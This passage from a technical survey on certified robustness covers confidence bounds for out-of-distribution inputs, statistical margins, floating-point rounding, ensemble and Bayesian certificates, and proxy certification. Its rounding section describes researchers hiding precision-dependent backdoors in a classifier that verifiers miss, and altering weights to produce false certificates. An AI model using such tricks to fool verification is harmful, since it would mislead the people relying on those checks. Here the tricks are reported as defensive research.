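An attacker may also have changed the input before it arrives. If the change is limited to a norm ball of radius ε, the original image is within ε of the received one, so bounds computed around the received image also cover the original. Some other changes are not symmetric, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. For example, if the attacker inserts words into a text, the defender has to certify the received text against deletions.

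### Inputs that belong to no class

Some inputs have no correct class, such as a picture of a chimpanzee given to a network whose ten classes of animals and vehicles don't include chimpanzees. Negative log-likelihood and Brier score can't be computed for such a picture because both require a correct class. The natural guarantee is then an upper limit on the network's confidence.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute this limit with interval propagation. They bound every difference between two logits over the ball, then put the bounds into the softmax formula. With ten classes, for example, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)) = 0.232. They train the network on its ordinary task and also train it to keep such limits low on a large collection of mostly unrelated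 pictures. Some of these pictures did show the ten classes, so in one version they enforced the limit only on the 80% of pictures where it was easiest to meet.

For one chimpanzee picture, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues guarantees a confidence below 22.7% in every class, even if each pixel changes by up to 0.01. With ten classes, the highest confidence cannot be below 10%. A network trained by an earlier method also had low confidence on the original picture, but an attack within the same pixel limit made it overconfident. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that their method loses almost no accuracy on the ordinary task, unlike most certified training.

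In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues extend the idea to networks whose outputs are random, such as those that use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, when making predictions. They require the average probability of every class to stay below a threshold. The same framework can express the condition that noisier inputs should produce higher average entropy, a measure of how evenly a forecast spreads its probability.

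Berrada and colleagues examined the limits of the certificates by asking how often a network gives a random CIFAR-10 image more confidence than a random image from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. For their largest dropout network and changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, they proved that this happens at least 29.5% of the time, while the baseline method gave a lower bound of 0%. Random confidence values would give 50%, so even the better guarantee is weak. Under attack, the network still gave the CIFAR-10 image more confidence 67.4% of the time.

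### From test images to a population

Wei and colleagues certified averages over only 100 test images. Extending these averages to the population the images came from requires a statistical argument, such as Hoeffding's inequality for the Brier score.

Suppose the n test images are independent draws from the population, and the developer did not use them to train or choose the network. Each certified bound lies between 0 and 2 (any larger bound can be replaced by 2). With 95% confidence, the population average of the bounds is then at most the test average plus

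2√(ln 20 / (2n))

Here 20 is 1/0.05. The margin is 0.245 for 100 images and 0.0245 for 10,000. Since each bound is at least as high as the worst score for its image, the result also limits the population's average worst score. For the large MNIST ensemble at 6/256, the certified average is 0.032 and the population limit is 0.277, of which 0.245 is sampling margin.

Using the same images to choose a network and to certify it makes the margin larger. If a developer certifies 20 networks on 100 images and reports the best, the inequality has to hold for all 20 networks at once. The 20 in the formula then becomes 400, and the margin rises to 0.346.

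Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so its bound is loose when nearly all of them are low. Counting images can give a stronger result. If all 100 sampled images have certified Brier scores below 1/2, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of the population has certified scores below 1/2. If the true share were 97% or lower, the chance of all 100 images scoring below 1/2 would be less than 5%.

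Because the NLL has no upper limit, the average bound over a sample can be far below the population average. Suppose one image in 1,000 has an NLL bound of 500 and the others have bounds near zero. The population average is about 0.5, but about 90% of samples of 100 images contain none of the high-bound images, so their average is near zero.

One remedy is to cap the score. If every NLL above 5 counts as 5, the margin is 0.061 for 10,000 images, but the guarantee covers only the capped score. Another is to change the classifier by mixing 99% of its forecast with 1% of the uniform one. With ten classes, every probability is then at least 0.001, so the NLL never exceeds log 1,000, or 6.91. Mixing adds at most about 0.01 to the NLL of any image, and any certified minimum for p_y converts directly into one for the mixed forecast. The margin is 0.085 for 10,000 images, but 0.85 for 100.

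### Changes outside the ball

A small norm ball leaves out many ordinary changes. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel sideways turns some black pixels white, which puts the new image at an ℓ∞ distance of nearly 1 from the original. The largest radius in the ensemble tests was 6/256, far too small to include that shift.

For a rotation, a verifier can treat the angle as the unknown. It computes the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a narrow range of angles, say a tenth of a degree, and passes these limits through the network as usual. Repeating this for neighbouring ranges gives a sound bound for every angle covered. This works because a formula describes the rotated image.

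No such formula exists for fog, a new camera or a different group of patients. For these changes, one can instead bound the average score over every population close enough to the tested one. Two short calculations show the assumptions behind such guarantees. In both, b is the certified average Brier score for the original population at radius ε.

In one, each image moves some distance and keeps its label, and the average distance is at most ρ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/ε of the images moves farther than ε. The other images obey the certificate, and a Brier score is never above 2, so the new average is at most

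b + 2ρ/ε

If b is 0.032 at a radius of 6/256 and the average image moves by 0.3/256, the limit is 0.132.

In the other case, a share δ of the new images comes from an unknown source and the rest from the original population. The average Brier score is then at most (1 − δ)b + 2δ, which is 0.229 for the same b and δ = 0.1. This bound holds for any kind of weather that affects at most a tenth of the images.

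Both limits depend on a number, ρ or δ, that cannot be estimated from the original population's data. It must be estimated from the new population or assumed. Both limits also start from a population value of b, so the sampling margin still applies.

Berrada and colleagues certify a network against all noise distributions in which the noise changes each pixel by at most 0.04, averages to zero, and is independent from pixel to pixel. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who coordinates changes across pixels. In a test that separated handwritten digits from letters, using the zero-average and independence conditions raised the guaranteed rate at which digits get more confidence than letters from 5.4% to 23.2%, which is still below the 50% expected by chance.

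### Solvers that stop early

SCS, the solver used to compute the ensemble bounds, is approximate. If it stops slightly below the maximum, the value it returns is too low to be a sound upper bound.

The small network used earlier to explain relaxations shows the problem. Its inputs x_1 and x_2 lie between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation requires

h ≤ 0.75(x_1 − x_2 + 1) + 0.75

Under this constraint, the maximum of v = h − x_1 is 2.5. A solver that stops at x_1 = −0.99 and x_2 = −1 returns 2.4975. This is still a valid upper bound because the network's true maximum is only 2, but with a tighter relaxation, a solver that stops early may return a value below the true maximum.

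The repair uses a multiplier λ, which can be any number that is not negative. The right side of the constraint minus h is never negative, so adding λ times this difference can only raise the objective:

v ≤ h − x_1 + λ(0.75(x_1 − x_2 + 1) + 0.75 − h)

The new expression is linear, and each variable has its own known range, with h between 0 and 3, so the maximum is reached by setting each variable to one end of its range. This maximum is 2.5 with λ = 1 and 2.515 with λ = 0.99. A slightly wrong multiplier loosens the bound but keeps it sound. Many solvers return a multiplier for each constraint, called the dual solution, along with their main answer.

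Berrada and colleagues prove that any choice of multipliers in their framework gives a valid upper bound. Their algorithm can therefore approximate its calculations while searching for good multipliers. Only the final evaluation has to be exact or an overestimate.

The softmax constraints in the ensemble problem are curved, which makes the final evaluation harder. Replacing each curve with a tangent plane, as Wei and colleagues do for attention networks, would keep the bound sound and make the evaluation as simple as in the example.

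### Networks that round

Even an exact solution describes a network that computes with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, so computers round after each operation. For example, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding removes the 1, but gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built hidden switches into an MNIST network using sums whose computed value depends on the precision or order of the additions. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another depended on the order of additions. On one graphics card setup, it misclassified nearly everything when it processed images one at a time, but worked normally with batches of ten. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably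 detected the switches that depended on precision.

A verifier that runs in exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the deployed network rounds. Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He found false label certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at ℓ2 radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none for images from the test sets.

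Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights, adding a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in floating point. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet 24 of the network's 9,549 certified test images now had false certificates at the usual radius. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, 7.9% of the certificates were false. Rounding is therefore a serious concern when a network comes from an untrusted source, though a minor one when the developer trained it.

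Murray corrects for rounding by bounding how far it can move the network's outputs anywhere in the ball and making the certificate allow for that much movement. This removed few certificates on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those removed. The same correction works for the NLL. If rounding moves no logit by more than η, it adds at most 2η to the NLL, by the sensitivity bound derived earlier.

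The certificate must also allow for rounding error in the softmax and the logarithm. If the correct class's logit is 110 below that of the only other class, the true NLL is about 110, but e^(−110) rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A program that computes the probability before taking its logarithm therefore returns an infinite NLL.

Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding, but current tools are not ready for this. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) gave eight general software verifiers 912 tasks based on neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong.

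Papers on softmax bounds generally leave open whether the bounds still hold when computed in floating point. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, for example, proved that their method is sound in real arithmetic but ran their main experiments in ordinary floating point.

### Averages and their components

A certificate for an ensemble's average forecast does not bound the loss of each network in the ensemble. Suppose an ensemble of five networks always gives the correct class an average probability of at least 0.8, so its NLL is at most 0.223. Four of the networks could give that class a probability of 1 while the fifth gives it 0, so a developer who later runs only one of the five to save time has no guarantee. However, if every network has an NLL of at most b throughout the ball, so does their average forecast.

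A certificate for a smoothed classifier likewise does not cover the base network, whose confidence may collapse in a region too small to have much effect on the average over noise. An attacker who can query the base network without noise can exploit that region.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, and averages the forecasts of networks drawn from it. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) give two different certificates for such networks in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. One bounds the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe throughout the perturbation ball, and the other bounds the range of the averaged forecast.

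Certificates for the individual networks and for their averaged forecast can differ completely. For example, three equally likely networks might each have a different weak point in the ball. Each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 at its own weak point and 0.95 at the other two. The average is then 0.7 at all three points, so the averaged prediction stays correct even though every network fails at one of them. Only the certificate for the averaged forecast bounds the NLL or Brier score of the Bayesian prediction.

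Wicker and colleagues bound the average probability of a class by drawing sets of weights from the posterior and putting a small box around each. They find the lowest probability of the class in each box over all the permitted inputs and weights. They average these minimums, weighting each by its box's posterior probability and using zero for weights outside the boxes. If the boxes contain 90% of the posterior and the correct class always has a probability of at least 0.8 inside them, the average is at least 0.72.

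In one test with two classes of traffic sign, a certificate guarantees that the network gives the correct class of a speed limit sign a probability of at least 0.81 for any change of up to 2/255 per pixel, so the NLL is at most 0.211. A second certificate, which needs no label, guarantees that neither class can reach a probability of 0.75 for a nonsense sign. Below that threshold, the network is considered uncertain in this test.

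Bayesian certificates also depend on which posterior they cover. Berrada and colleagues cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations, so their certificate applies to the truncated network and not to the original one. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) calculate in *BNN-DP* that, for a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, this leaves only 0.1% of the original posterior. A single weight is within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, but the chance that about 2,500 independent weights all are is roughly 0.1%.

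Adams and colleagues instead bound the average over the whole distribution, working backwards one layer at a time. For two small CIFAR-10 networks, however, they could certify the label only within an average radius of at most 0.00011, less than 3% of one brightness level. The distribution they cover also only approximates the network's posterior, because computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible.

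### Scale and cheaper substitutes

Deterministic verifiers still scale poorly to large models. Manino and colleagues put the practical limit at a few million neurons, and the ensembles with certified scores were far smaller. Transformers are even harder to verify. For a small model with one complete transformer block, trained on pictures of clothing, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi raised the share of certified labels at a radius of 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%.

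Randomized smoothing works with larger networks but has to run them many times. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most of these runs with a proxy, a test that needs little compute. A simple proxy approves an input if the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The approval is false if an attacker has changed the input's predicted label. To set the threshold, the researchers compare the proxy with the full certificate on a separate set of unlabelled images. They raise the threshold until false approvals are rare enough, allowing for perturbations and the limited number of images.

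On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and a 5% limit on false approvals, the results were:

| Method | Images certified | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

Fifty of the proxy's 51 runs choose the label. The certification step itself takes one run instead of 1,950.

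The saving requires giving up soundness for individual inputs. The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. Since the proxy approved 56.11%, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false without breaking the limit. The errors could also be concentrated in one group. If a rare disease accounts for 5% of a hospital's images, the proxy could falsely approve every one of them. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or group. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a higher error rate.

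The method controls label changes but not scores. A similar proxy for the Brier score would weaken the guarantee less if the goal were only to limit the average score. If its bounds failed for 5% of inputs, those failures could add at most 0.1 to the average, because no Brier score exceeds 2. For the NLL, even a tiny share of failures could make the average arbitrarily large unless the developer capped the score or kept every predicted probability above a fixed positive minimum.
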